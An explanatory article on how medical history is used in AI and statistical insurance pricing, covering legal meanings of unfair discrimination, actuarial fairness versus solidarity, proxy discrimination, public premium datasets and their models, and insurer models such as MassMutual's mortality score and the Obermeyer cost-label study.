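# Medical history and health conditions in AI insurance pricing: fairness and discrimination

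## How medical history enters an insurance price

Insurance is a contract in which a company takes on the cost of an uncertain event, such as illness, disability or death, in return for a payment called the premium. Before selling most kinds of personal cover, the company decides whether to insure the applicant and on what terms, a step called underwriting. The applicant's medical history strongly influences these decisions for life and disability cover. Diabetes, a past operation or a parent's cancer can each be a rating factor, meaning a fact about a person that changes the premium.

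Insurers have asked applicants about their health and habits for more than a century. They first relied on printed tables and underwriters' judgement, and now often use statistical models, some built by machine learning. People have disputed the fairness of the practice for about as long. Medical facts predict cost, but people mostly do not choose to be ill, and the law may protect them as disabled or as carriers of a genetic risk. Health records can also act as a proxy for sex or ancestry in a model that has no field for either.

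### From questionnaire to premium

An imaginary 45-year-old woman applies for life insurance that pays €200,000 if she dies within the year. She has diabetes and had one operation some years ago, and her mother had cancer. Every amount and surcharge in her case is invented.

*Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (van Bekkum, 2026) describes the usual steps in pricing insurance. The insurer collects facts about the applicant and places her in a risk pool, a group of people with the same characteristics. It uses past claims in that pool to estimate how likely she is to claim and how large the claim would be, which together give the expected claim cost. It then adds its own costs and applies any discounts.

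The insurer gets her information from a questionnaire and her medical records. US life insurers can obtain such records as part of an application, and the records may include genetic test results, according to *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025). Suppose the insurer's table shows two deaths a year per 1,000 people of her age. The expected claim is then 0.002 × €200,000, or €400. An underwriter working by hand raises this by 75% for the diabetes, adds nothing for the operation, which healed well, and then raises the result by 10% for the mother's cancer, which gives €770. Adding 20% for expenses and profit brings the premium to €924.

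Another underwriter might have reached a different figure, or turned her down. The NAIC's *Model Regulation on Unfair Discrimination in Life and Health Insurance* (1979), a template from the association of US state insurance regulators, noted that many insurers had several classes of extra premium, while others only accepted or rejected applicants. It also allowed insurers to sell a policy that excludes risks from an existing impairment.

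A generalised linear model (GLM), the standard regression of actuaries, does the same arithmetic with numbers estimated from data. A person fixes its form before fitting it, choosing which facts enter and how they combine. A common form is a product:

expected cost = base × factor for age × factor for diabetes × factor for operation × factor for mother's cancer

Fitting the model means finding the factor values that best match past claims, so the 1.75 for diabetes now comes from the data instead of an underwriter's judgment. Other machine-learning models, such as ensembles of decision trees or neural networks, can also find combinations of factors that nobody proposed. For instance, they can detect that an operation matters only in diabetics over 40. Van Bekkum notes that the process otherwise stays much the same, with riskier people paying more.

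What a model learns depends on its label, the quantity the modeller trains it to predict. The label might be claims cost, death within some number of years, or the premium that earlier underwriters charged, in which case the model reproduces their habits whether or not those habits reflected cost. A label that accurately records medical outcomes can also mislead. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained a neural network to sort pneumonia patients by risk and found that it ranked people with asthma as low risk. Pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals treated them much faster, and the data showed good outcomes for them as a result.

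Such models have replaced tables and judgement more in some countries than in others. *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarises a survey of 161 life insurers by US regulators. About 58% of the insurers used AI models, planned to use them, or planned to explore them, under a definition that included GLMs. Twenty-nine companies used a model to assign applicants' risk classes, and 29 used one to approve or deny applications automatically. Medical data went into 30% of the pricing and underwriting models, and it almost always came from outside the company. According to van Bekkum, most European insurers seem more hesitant, though one British insurer uses bank-account data and credit ratings to pre-approve people for life cover.

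### Which kinds of insurance use it

Insurers commonly ask about health when they sell life, disability, long-term care or travel insurance, or the life cover that a lender may require with a mortgage. The law often bars health insurers from basing prices on health, though US health insurers could do so until the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Avraham (2018) observes in *Discrimination and insurance* that many US states forbid health insurers to use genetic information but hardly regulate its use in life or disability insurance.

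Avraham gives a moral reason for treating types of insurance differently. A person without health insurance may struggle to take part in society at all, whereas travel insurance is closer to an ordinary commodity. Avraham leaves open where life and disability cover fall between the two. The reinsurer Gen Re gives a practical reason. It argues that equal pricing works where everyone takes part and nobody chooses the size of the benefit. But people buy individual life and disability cover voluntarily and choose the amount.

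Health insurers can still use AI where health-based premiums are banned. In a survey announced by the NAIC (2025), 84% of 93 US health insurers said they used it. The purposes listed included prior authorisation of treatment, disease management, fraud detection and sales, but not setting premiums by health.

### Two meanings of "unfair discrimination"

In insurance law, "unfair discrimination" has traditionally meant charging different prices for equal risk. Barry and Charpentier trace the idea to 1909, when the Kansas insurance regulator described a fair rating as one that treats similar people alike. The NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021), a model law for states to copy, forbids life insurers to discriminate unfairly between "individuals of the same class and equal expectation of life". For health insurance, the comparison is between people who present "essentially the same hazard".

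Under this meaning, a diabetic applicant has no grievance if diabetics really do die at the rate her surcharge implies, but she does if another diabetic with the same outlook pays less. The 1979 regulation applies the same idea to illness by barring insurers from charging a different rate solely because of a physical or mental impairment, unless sound actuarial principles or actual or reasonably anticipated experience support the difference. In Avraham's judgement, no one really knows what counts as a sound actuarial principle. Gen Re reads the rules as requiring insurers to distinguish between people, because rates must be appropriate to the risk.

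Equality law limits different treatment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, race or disability. A court looks at who is harmed and whether the insurer can justify the harm. Accurate statistics may help the insurer's case but don't settle it. In *Norris*, a 1983 case about women's pensions, the US Supreme Court held that even a true generalisation about a group cannot justify treating people according to their group. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ended an exception that had allowed insurers to set premiums by sex when accurate data supported the difference. The European Commission then took the view that insurers could still use age and disability as rating factors. Van Bekkum uses "discrimination" only for legally protected traits and "unfair differentiation" for other cases, such as Dutch car insurers charging neighbours different prices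 based on house number.

The two meanings were in conflict by the late 1800s. In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge Black customers more than white ones. Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, responded in 1896 with a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans. He argued that equal rates would be statistically inequitable, so the only way to obey the law was not to insure Black customers. Barry and Charpentier add that Hoffman treated the difference in mortality as innate, where others would have looked for social and environmental causes.

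### Three complaints about a medical rating factor

People may object to pricing by medical history because the insured person did not choose the condition, because the condition is itself protected, or because it reveals something else that is protected. A rule that addresses one of these objections can leave the others unresolved.

The complaint about choice rests on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which follows from a person's own gambles, and brute luck, which does not. Having a mother who had cancer is clearly brute luck. Diabetes is less clear, because weight and diet contribute to type 2 but are not known to cause type 1. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a genetic disposition might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Had he been right, even smoking, which looks like a choice, would have been partly inherited. The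 law does not consistently distinguish between what people can and cannot choose either. Avraham points out that religion is protected although people can change it, and that insurers price life cover by age although nobody can change their age. Pricing by age may be easier to accept because everyone who lives long enough is young at one time and old at another.

A person can object that their condition is legally protected without showing that it was bad luck. If the law treats diabetes as a disability, the insurer needs a legal ground for the surcharge, even if the person's own habits caused the illness. If the law treats cancer in an applicant's mother as genetic information, the insurer may have to ignore it entirely. Much depends on the type of insurance. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, for example, does not apply to life insurance.

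The complaint that a condition reveals something else concerns proxy discrimination, in which permitted facts carry information about a protected characteristic missing from the model's data. Suppose the applicant's operation was a hysterectomy. A model with no field for sex can still distinguish her from nearly all men, and if women in the past data cost less to insure for unrelated reasons, the pricing factor for the operation will reflect part of that difference. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) defines this implicit learning mathematically and works through a health insurance example with a GLM and a neural network, so the problem is not limited to complex models. Other data can also act as proxies for medical facts. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Barry and Charpentier quote, expect a model without genetic tests or family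 history to use television viewing, spending and location instead.

All three complaints can apply to an accurate price. A surcharge that does not match the group's real cost is a separate problem, and actuaries object to it as much as anyone.

### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Behind these disputes lie two ideas of what a fair premium is. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person pays the expected cost of their own risk. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes it as

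D<sub>i</sub> = E(Y<sub>i</sub>)

where D<sub>i</sub> is the premium of person i, Y<sub>i</sub> is that person's claims over the year, and E stands for the expected value. Solidarity is the principle that people at low risk share the cost of people at high risk. If 90 of 100 applicants have an expected cost of €400 and ten diabetics have one of €700, equal premiums come to €430. Each healthy person pays €30 more than their expected cost and each diabetic €270 less.

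Defenders of actuarial fairness see insurance as an exchange, which is fair when both sides receive things of similar value. They add that nobody should have to pay for the recklessness of others, and that people who bear none of the cost of their risks may take more of them. *Better Together?* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021), which reviews the debate, also describes the practical worry about adverse selection, in which low-risk people tend to leave and high-risk people tend to join when everyone pays the same price.

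Defenders of solidarity hold that insurance exists to spread the cost of misfortunes outside a person's control, and that being at high risk is often one of those misfortunes. The diabetic who pays €700 is unlucky to have the illness and then also pays a higher premium because of it. Under actuarial fairness, by contrast, Donahue and Barocas note that it doesn't matter whether she is responsible for her risk. Baumann, following earlier writers, distinguishes risk solidarity, which is solidarity between people at different risk, from two other kinds. Chance solidarity is found in all insurance and means that people facing similar risks cover those who suffer a loss, while income solidarity means that the better-off subsidise the poor.

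An insurer can also let a restricted fact count in part. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, require that, among people alike in every unrestricted rating factor, the lowest premium be at least a fraction α of the highest. At α = 1 they all pay the same, and at α = 0 the restricted fact counts in full. If diabetes were the restricted fact, the insurer of those 100 people could meet an α of 0.8 and still cover expected claims by charging €420 to people without diabetes and €525 to people with it.

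One objection to the definition of actuarial fairness is that nobody observes E(Y<sub>i</sub>). An insurer sees whether the applicant died this year, which is partly chance, but not her probability of dying. It can compute the average for a group she belongs to, but she belongs to many, such as people aged 45, people aged 45 with diabetes, and people aged 45 with well-controlled diabetes and a mother who had cancer. Each group gives a different average, and each average is correct for its group. Baumann identifies this as the old reference-class problem in probability and concludes that actuarial fairness can serve as the moral outlook behind a tariff but not as a test that anyone could run on a pricing model.

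Actuaries have long answered that finer classes and better data bring the estimate closer to the true risk, even if the two never match. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) includes this gap in its mathematical model. Each type of policyholder has a benchmark price, but the insurer may be unable to observe the type, and the tariff sets prices by class. The 1979 NAIC regulation lets the insurer decide the number and size of the classes, so whether the applicant and a healthier diabetic are "of the same class", and therefore entitled to the same price, depends in part on the groups the insurer chose.

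## Premium models trained on public medical-history data

Insurers and hospitals keep their records confidential, so outside researchers modeling premiums often use data from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. One Kaggle dataset, Medical Insurance Premium Prediction, lists the medical history of 986 people and the price of a year's health insurance for each. Students and academics have trained many models on it since 2021. The models predict the prices reasonably well, but this is poor evidence that the prices were fair, because the models were trained to reproduce past premiums.

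### What the dataset contains

The dataset in *Machine Learning For An Explainable Cost Prediction of Medical Insurance* (Orji and Ukwandu, 2023) has ten facts about each person. Four are numbers: age, height, weight and the number of major operations. The other six are yes-or-no fields for diabetes, blood pressure problems, organ transplants, chronic disease such as asthma or heart disease, allergies, and cancer in a blood relative. There is no field for sex. Ages range from 18 to 66. About 42% of people are recorded as having diabetes, 18% a chronic disease, 12% a family history of cancer and 6% a transplant. Premiums range from 15,000 to 40,000 a year, with an average of about 24,300.

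Nobody has properly documented where the data came from. Orji and Ukwandu cite only the Kaggle page. *Health Insurance Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by a professor and three students at a college in Maharashtra, adds that nearly 1,000 customers supplied the data voluntarily and that the premiums are in Indian rupees. It doesn't name an insurer or a year, or explain how the customers were found. It is also a weak authority, because it was published with the instruction "mention specific models used" where the list of models should be.

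Other details in the dataset also raise doubts. Six per cent of the people in it are transplant recipients, which is implausibly high for ordinary insurance customers. The 2024 paper defines the diabetes field as abnormal blood sugar, while Orji and Ukwandu define it as being diabetic or not, so the 42% may include many people without a diagnosis. The lowest, median and highest premiums and both quartiles are all whole thousands, which suggests that the premiums came from a price list, though whoever made the dataset could also have made them up.

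### A second dataset with similar names

Many papers on "insurance premiums" use a different Kaggle dataset, which has no medical history. Its fields are age, sex, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), number of children, smoking and US region. It has 1,338 rows, and its label is the medical costs billed by health insurance, according to *US Health Insurance Data*, part of the documentation for RESI, a package for the statistical language R. Baselight's *Medical Cost Personal Datasets*, a copy of the Kaggle description, traces the dataset to Brett Lantz's textbook *Machine Learning with R*.

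The names are confusing. The dataset appears on OpenML as *Insurance-Premium-Data* (2022), and its uploader admits to not knowing exactly where it came from. *Machine Learning-Based Regression Framework to Predict Health Insurance Premiums* (2022) trained a neural network on the same kinds of information and reported an accuracy of 92.72%. In *Evaluating TabPFN*, Shawosh, Nisar and Alwahaishi (2026) use a third, larger dataset as their main one. They describe its label as total medical expenses in the text but as the insurance premium price in a table.

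Premiums reflect what an insurer decided to charge, so a model trained on them copies the insurer's surcharges. A model trained on medical bills, which record what happened to patients, avoids this problem but has others.

### How well the models predict premiums

Orji and Ukwandu trained three models, each combining many decision trees, on the premium dataset. They used about 75% of the records for training and the rest for testing. Shawosh and colleagues tested five models on a dataset with 986 rows and 11 columns, which is almost certainly the same one. One of the five was TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on artificial tables, so it can make predictions from a new table without further training.

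In the results below, R² is the share of the variation in premiums that the model accounts for, and the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual premium.

| Study | Model | R² | Average error (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orji and Ukwandu | XGBoost | 0.865 | 1,443 |
| Orji and Ukwandu | Gradient-boosting machine | 0.847 | 1,726 |
| Orji and Ukwandu | Random forest | 0.840 | 1,380 |
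| Shawosh and colleagues | TabPFN | 0.831 | 904 |
| Shawosh and colleagues | Random forest | 0.826 | 1,246 |
| Shawosh and colleagues | XGBoost | 0.824 | 1,480 |
| Shawosh and colleagues | CatBoost | 0.795 | 1,695 |
| Shawosh and colleagues | FT-Transformer | 0.726 | 2,299 |

An error of 1,443 rupees is about 6% of the average premium. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Shawosh and colleagues averaged over five ways of splitting the data, while Orji and Ukwandu's figures come from a single test set. When Orji and Ukwandu averaged over five splits of their training data, XGBoost's R² was 0.745. They attribute the higher test-set R² of 0.865 to better settings, but the test set held only about 250 people, so chance may have contributed.

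TabPFN's average error was 27% lower than the random forest's, but its R² was barely higher. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, which probably remained because some people's premiums depend on facts missing from the dataset.

To examine how each fact affected the predicted price, Orji and Ukwandu used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it, and plots of how each person's predicted price changed as one fact varied. Age and BMI mattered most. Chronic disease and transplants raised the price considerably in all three models. Family cancer history was among the most influential facts in every model according to SHAP, but the plots showed only a small increase in two of the three. Diabetes had almost no effect, and in the random forest it seemed to lower the price.

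Having had more operations lowered the price in every model. It would be odd for an insurer to give a discount for surgery, and Orji and Ukwandu don't explain the result. Older people have usually had more operations, so the models may have divided the effect of age between age and number of operations. Alternatively, the few people with two or three operations may have had cheap policies. Shawosh and colleagues similarly found that, in their main dataset, people without a hereditary disease had higher claims than people with one. Findings like these make it risky to treat the models as a guide to medical risk.

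### Past premiums as a label

A model that copies past premiums also copies any unfair surcharges in them. Suppose chronic disease adds 2,000 rupees to an insurer's expected costs but the insurer charges 5,000 extra. An accurate model would also add 5,000. A model that added only the justified 2,000 would be wrong by 3,000 rupees for the 18% of people with chronic disease. Even if its other predictions were perfect, its average error would be 540 rupees, so it would score worse on the usual measures of accuracy than the model that copied the full surcharge.

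The Kaggle dataset contains no claims, so nobody can use it to check for such an overcharge. Actuarial fairness and the traditional legal test both require information about cost, so nobody can apply them either. It also isn't clear that the insurer charged extra for chronic disease itself. Orji and Ukwandu list the scope of cover, the type of plan and the deductible (what the policyholder pays before the insurer contributes) among the main influences on price. The dataset has none of these, so people with chronic disease may have paid more because they bought more cover.

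Copying a tariff can help customers estimate what price to expect, and Orji and Ukwandu had such buyers partly in mind. A regulator who can't see an insurer's formula could also train a model on its quotes to estimate what the insurer charges for an illness. But if an insurer uses the copy to set prices and then trains its next model on those prices, the 5,000-rupee surcharge could persist even after better treatment has made the disease cheaper to insure.

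### Deleting the chronic-disease field

An insurer worried about the surcharge might delete the chronic-disease field and retrain the model. The result is an unaware price, which comes from a model that leaves out a characteristic and makes no other correction. People who are ill may see little change in their price. Diabetes and high blood pressure are chronic conditions with their own fields, so any surcharge for them would stay. The remaining fields may also predict whether someone has a chronic disease.

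Suppose that 180 of 1,000 customers have a chronic disease and pay 5,000 rupees extra for it. Of these, 162 have a combination of diabetes, high weight and past surgery, which only 41 of the other 820 customers share. After the chronic-disease field is deleted, the model can still learn that the 203 people with this combination paid an average of 162/203 × 5,000, or about 3,990 rupees extra. It adds that amount to each of their premiums and about 113 rupees to everyone else's. People with chronic disease now pay 3,602 rupees extra on average, and people without it pay 307.

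About two-thirds of the original gap is still there, and 41 people pay nearly 4,000 rupees for a disease they don't have. Where the surcharge is a fixed amount, as here, there is a simple rule for what survives:

remaining gap = original surcharge × R²

In this formula, R² measures how well the remaining facts predict chronic disease. It is 0.66 in the example.

R² may be much lower in the Kaggle dataset, where Orji and Ukwandu found no strong correlations among the facts except for those involving age. If chronic disease had a correlation of 0.1 with one remaining fact and none with the others, R² would be 0.01 and the deletion would remove 99% of the gap. Combinations of facts might predict chronic disease better than any single one, but deletion could still work quite well on this dataset. Someone who tried it there might then expect too much of it elsewhere, because an insurer that also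 holds prescriptions or hospital records can probably infer most chronic diseases without a field for them.

### Why feature importance is not a fairness test

Researchers often publish a chart that ranks facts by their importance to a model. SHAP, the usual method, starts from the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. It divides this difference among the person's facts, giving fact j the contribution

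φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where p is the number of facts, S runs through every possible set of the other facts, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the facts in S are known. In other words, SHAP adds the fact to every combination of the others and takes a weighted average of the changes. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) shows how to simulate the absence of a fact, such as a past cancer, by substituting the value of another person drawn at random. This can create unrealistic people when facts are related, and *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) warns that the initial version of SHAP assumes the facts are independent.

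An importance chart typically shows the average size of a fact's contributions across everyone in the data, which can hide a large surcharge on a small group. If a model adds up surcharges, and a condition adds s rupees to the price for a share q of people, the average size of its contribution is 2q(1 − q)s. In the Kaggle dataset, 6% of people have had transplants and 47% have blood pressure problems. An invented surcharge of 7,000 rupees for transplants would have an importance of about 790 rupees, and one of 1,600 rupees for blood pressure problems would have an importance of about 800. The two bars would be almost the same length, although the transplant surcharge is more than four times as large.

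Feature importance also doesn't measure whether a surcharge matches the cost of an illness, and a low importance score for sex or race doesn't rule out proxy discrimination. Testing fairness requires comparing what different groups pay, or how large the model's errors are for each group. The premium dataset has no field for sex, race or religion, so researchers can't use it to make those comparisons across these groups.

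### A Bayesian model with a fairness evaluation

Studies of insurance pricing have seldom reported such comparisons. *Machine Learning-Based Regression Framework to Predict Health Insurance Premiums* mentions in its literature review the worry that pricing algorithms could create new kinds of prejudice and exclusion, but its main result is an accuracy figure. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Accurate, Fair, and Uncertainty-Calibrated Healthcare Insurance Pricing* (Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In, 2026) goes further.

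The study used 2,772 records with the same seven columns as the dataset that has no medical history. Baselight's *Medical Insurance Price Prediction* describes a Kaggle version of about this size, which has roughly twice as many rows as the 1,338-row version. The study doesn't describe a check for repeated rows. If the larger version repeats people, some may have appeared in both the training and test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

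The model combines seven neural networks. It makes each prediction 100 times with random parts of the networks switched off, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Its R² was 0.892, compared with 0.842 for XGBoost.

To evaluate fairness, the researchers classed a person as high-cost if their predicted charges were above the 75th percentile. They then measured the difference between groups in the share of people classed as high-cost. A difference of zero would mean demographic parity at that cut-off.

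| Groups compared | XGBoost | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.157 | 0.073 |
| Age groups | 0.213 | 0.099 |
| US regions | 0.188 | 0.066 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.079 |

The average gap was 57% smaller with the Bayesian model. The researchers also tested equalised odds, which requires the model to classify people equally well in every group, both those with high actual costs and those with low actual costs. The average difference was below 0.043.

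These results are less impressive than they look, because the study describes no penalty for group differences during training, and the smaller gaps seem to be a side effect of using a different model. The study also tests only one cut-off, the top quarter. Women and men could be equally likely to fall in that quarter even if one sex paid more throughout the rest of the range. Netayawijit and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold and the choice of groups.

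The figures for sex also show that importance charts can mislead. Sex accounted for only about 2% of total SHAP importance, yet the model classed 27.81% of men and 22.21% of women as high-cost. (That difference is 0.056, which does not match the 0.073 in the study's own comparison.) The researchers attribute most of the difference to higher rates of smoking and higher BMI among men, and argue that gaps with an actuarial justification are not bias. That view is defensible, but it weakens their use of the smaller gap as evidence of fairness, because shrinking a gap that partly reflects real differences in cost is not necessarily an improvement.

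The study cannot show whether the model treats people with health conditions fairly, because its data include no diagnoses, operations or family history. The closest measures are BMI and smoking, and the researchers didn't compare groups by either. They call the work a proof of concept and say future versions should add diagnoses and laboratory results, with safeguards against proxies.

Running the same tests on the premium dataset would not fill the gap. Demographic parity would require the model to class equal shares of people with and without chronic disease as high-price, which people will want only if they already favour solidarity over actuarial fairness. Equalised odds would measure errors against the premium the insurer charged, the only "actual" outcome in that dataset, so a model that copied every overcharge exactly would make no errors in either group and would pass.

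## Insurers' models that predict medical cost and death

Insurers hold records that the Kaggle datasets lack. A health insurer knows what each member's treatment cost, and a life insurer can find out which of its past applicants have died. A model trained on these outcomes predicts cost or death instead of copying old premiums, but its predictions also reflect whatever else affected the outcomes, including how easily people could see a doctor.

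Three studies from 2019 and 2020 describe such models in detail. The studies are now out of date, because most of their data come from 1999 to 2017 and insurers have since added new sources of medical information.

### Predicting the cost of an employer's health plan

About 150 million Americans have health insurance through an employer. The insurer sets a price for the whole group, usually for a year, and for larger employers US law lets it take the group's past claims into account. Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, report a test of renewal prices by Lumiata, a healthcare analytics company, and a large US insurer that they call "Delphi". Delphi's existing method combined two estimates:

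predicted cost = c × experience rate + (1 − c) × manual rate

The experience rate comes from the group's own past claims. The manual rate comes from averages for a wider population, adjusted for factors such as age, sex, area and industry. The weight c, which actuaries call credibility, lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of members and the length of their history. A small or new group therefore gets a price close to the manual rate.

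Lumiata first predicted each person's cost, then averaged the predictions for each employer. Its data included insurance claims with codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, as well as laboratory results, age, sex and past spending. These gave more than five million possible facts about each patient, of which the model used about 4,000. Past spending was the best predictor of future spending. The facts also included 771 counts of procedure codes, which cover surgery. Diagnosis codes can also record family history, such as a relative's cancer. US law limits the use of family history in group pricing, and the study doesn't mention whether Lumiata removed such codes. A second model then adjusted each employer's average, using facts such as whether the group was growing and how many of its members had high costs.

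The researchers built the model from records of 14 million members and tested it on 648 other employer groups with about 350,000 members. Delphi left out the last four months of data before each renewal because underwriters have to prepare quotes well in advance.

Lumiata's average error was about 19% of the average cost per member, compared with 24% for Delphi's model, an improvement of 20%. R² was 0.334 for Lumiata and 0.265 for Delphi, so both models left most of the variation between groups unexplained. Delphi's model was slightly better at ranking groups, as measured by the Gini index. The comparison is slightly inexact because Lumiata predicted the whole medical bill, while Delphi predicted only the insurer's share. Lumiata's gains were largest for groups with up to 500 members or less than eight months of claims, where Delphi's method relied most on averages.

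### Who gains when an insurer finds the cheaper groups

The study focused particularly on "concession opportunities", groups that would cost less than 95% of what Delphi predicted. Lumiata's model found 84% of them, and 65% of the groups it flagged were real opportunities.

Under the proposed rule, the underwriter would see a suggestion to cut a group's renewal quote by at least 5% if Lumiata forecast slower cost growth for that group than Delphi did. Otherwise the underwriter would see no suggestion. The researchers estimated that Delphi could have made such cuts for about half the groups and stayed profitable.

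Employers that get lower quotes benefit immediately, and the insurer benefits if they stay longer. Groups with expensive members get no discount, but the rule doesn't raise their price either. Whether they eventually pay more depends on what the cheaper groups would have done without the discount.

Suppose two firms of equal size have expected claims of $500 and $700 per member per month. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $600 and, ignoring expenses, breaks even. If a better model leads it to cut the first firm's price to $570, it must charge the second firm $630 to break even. But if the first firm would have left for a competitor without the discount, the second would have had to pay $700. In that case, the discount limits adverse selection and leaves both firms better off.

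The rule that prices only go down is a choice about how to use the forecast. Insurers could also use it to quote higher prices to groups with sick members, and Kshirsagar and colleagues mention "avoiding adverse risk" as a benefit of machine learning for insurers.

Employer plans also mix the two ideas of fairness. Colleagues share each other's costs, which is solidarity, but firms pay according to their own expected claims. In a firm with 100 insured members, one person who needs $240,000 of treatment a year adds $200 a month to the expected cost per member. An insurer whose model forecasts individual costs more accurately will charge more of that amount to the firm and less to other firms.

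### Predicting death at MassMutual

A life insurer needs to estimate when its customers will die. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto et al., 2019) describes a score that the US insurer MassMutual built to do this. MassMutual trained it on 15,700 deaths and about 908,000 applications from 1999 to 2014, all with laboratory tests. The company looked for deaths among all applicants, because its own claims would have missed people who never bought a policy or later gave it up.

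The model uses nearly 60 inputs, mainly body measurements, blood and urine tests, and answers to a health questionnaire. The tests in the data include cholesterol, blood sugar, and liver and kidney function. The questionnaire asks about personal and family medical history, and the training data include variables for major conditions such as cardiovascular disease. The company left prescription histories and driving records out of the model because it had too few old records of these kinds to link to deaths.

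Most applicants were still alive when the data ended, so the researchers could not simply train a model to predict age at death. They used a survival model, which learns from each person for as long as the records follow them. It estimates a cumulative hazard, Λ(t), which gives the probability S(t) of surviving for t years:

S(t) = e<sup>−Λ(t)</sup>

A ten-year hazard of 0.02, for example, means a 98% chance of surviving ten years. MassMutual ranks this hazard among applicants of the same sex, smoking status and five-year age band, and turns the rank into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for healthier people. A 35-year-old woman and a 55-year-old man can both score 87 but have very different risks of dying. About 14.4% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a heart condition, against 0.3% in the highest tenth.

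The score determines a risk class, and the class determines the premium. The researchers tested the score on about 650,000 old applications, which they grouped by similar age, sex, smoking status and year. Within each group, they put as many applicants in each class as human underwriters had, but chose them by score. After 15 years, the best class chosen by score would have had 6% fewer deaths than the best class chosen by the underwriters. A later paper from MassMutual, *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, reports a 9% reduction in claims in the healthiest pool.

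The model and the underwriters each detected risks that the other missed. On a scale where the underwriters' best class has a mortality of 100, applicants whom both put in the best class had a mortality of 84. The figure was 177 for applicants whom the model put in the best class but the underwriters rated below standard, and 226 for those whom the underwriters put in the best class but the model ranked below standard. This supports MassMutual's decision to combine the score with thousands of automatic rules and some human review. The rules can put an applicant in a worse class than the score alone would, for instance by ruling out a preferred rate for someone with a high body mass index.

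The number of places in each class was fixed, so every applicant the score moved into the best class displaced someone else. Maier and colleagues don't report who moved up or down by race or medical condition. They also don't publish the full list of inputs or their effects, so an outsider can't tell whether, or how much, a mother's cancer counts against an applicant. The company left out ethnicity and geography, but the paper describes this as only partial protection against unfairness.

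According to MassMutual (2019), other life insurers have been able to use a version of the score, called LifeScore360, since 2018 by uploading 48 facts about an applicant without identifying the person.

### When cost replaces illness

Medical cost is a less certain guide to health than death, which is a definite event. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that recorded costs reflect prices, access to care, benefit design and administrative processes as well as illness. The best-known evidence comes from a model used to decide who received extra help, not to set premiums.

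Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the study in *Science* in 2019, and Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The study examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

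The model used insurance claims from one year to predict total medical costs in the next. It had no field for race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Yet at the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less money was spent on their care, $1,801 less a year than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

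The formal test behind this result is calibration, which requires people with the same score R to have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

The score roughly passed the fairness test when the outcome Y was cost, but failed when Y was illness. Testing only against cost, the label the model was trained to predict, would have missed the problem, much as testing against past premiums would miss an overcharge.

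Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. One label was "avoidable cost", which means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
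| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose. In a separate simulation, the researchers kept the original score but replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

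The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### The same error can lower a premium

The first effect of a pricing model trained on cost would be to favour Black patients. A patient whose predicted cost was too low for their illness missed out on help in the care programme, but would pay less if an insurer used the same prediction to set a premium. Among people with equal numbers of chronic illnesses, a premium equal to expected cost would be about $1,801 a year lower for Black patients on average.

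A high cost score helps someone who wants a nurse to call but hurts someone who wants a cheaper policy. Kshirsagar and colleagues noticed this difference. They had no data on ethnicity and could not test their model for racial bias, but they suspected that such bias might be less of a problem for pricing because the label was financial. They also called for more work on what it means to give minority patients cheaper insurance because they use less care. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) makes a related criticism that most definitions of fairness consider only a model's inputs and outputs, and not how the outputs affect people.

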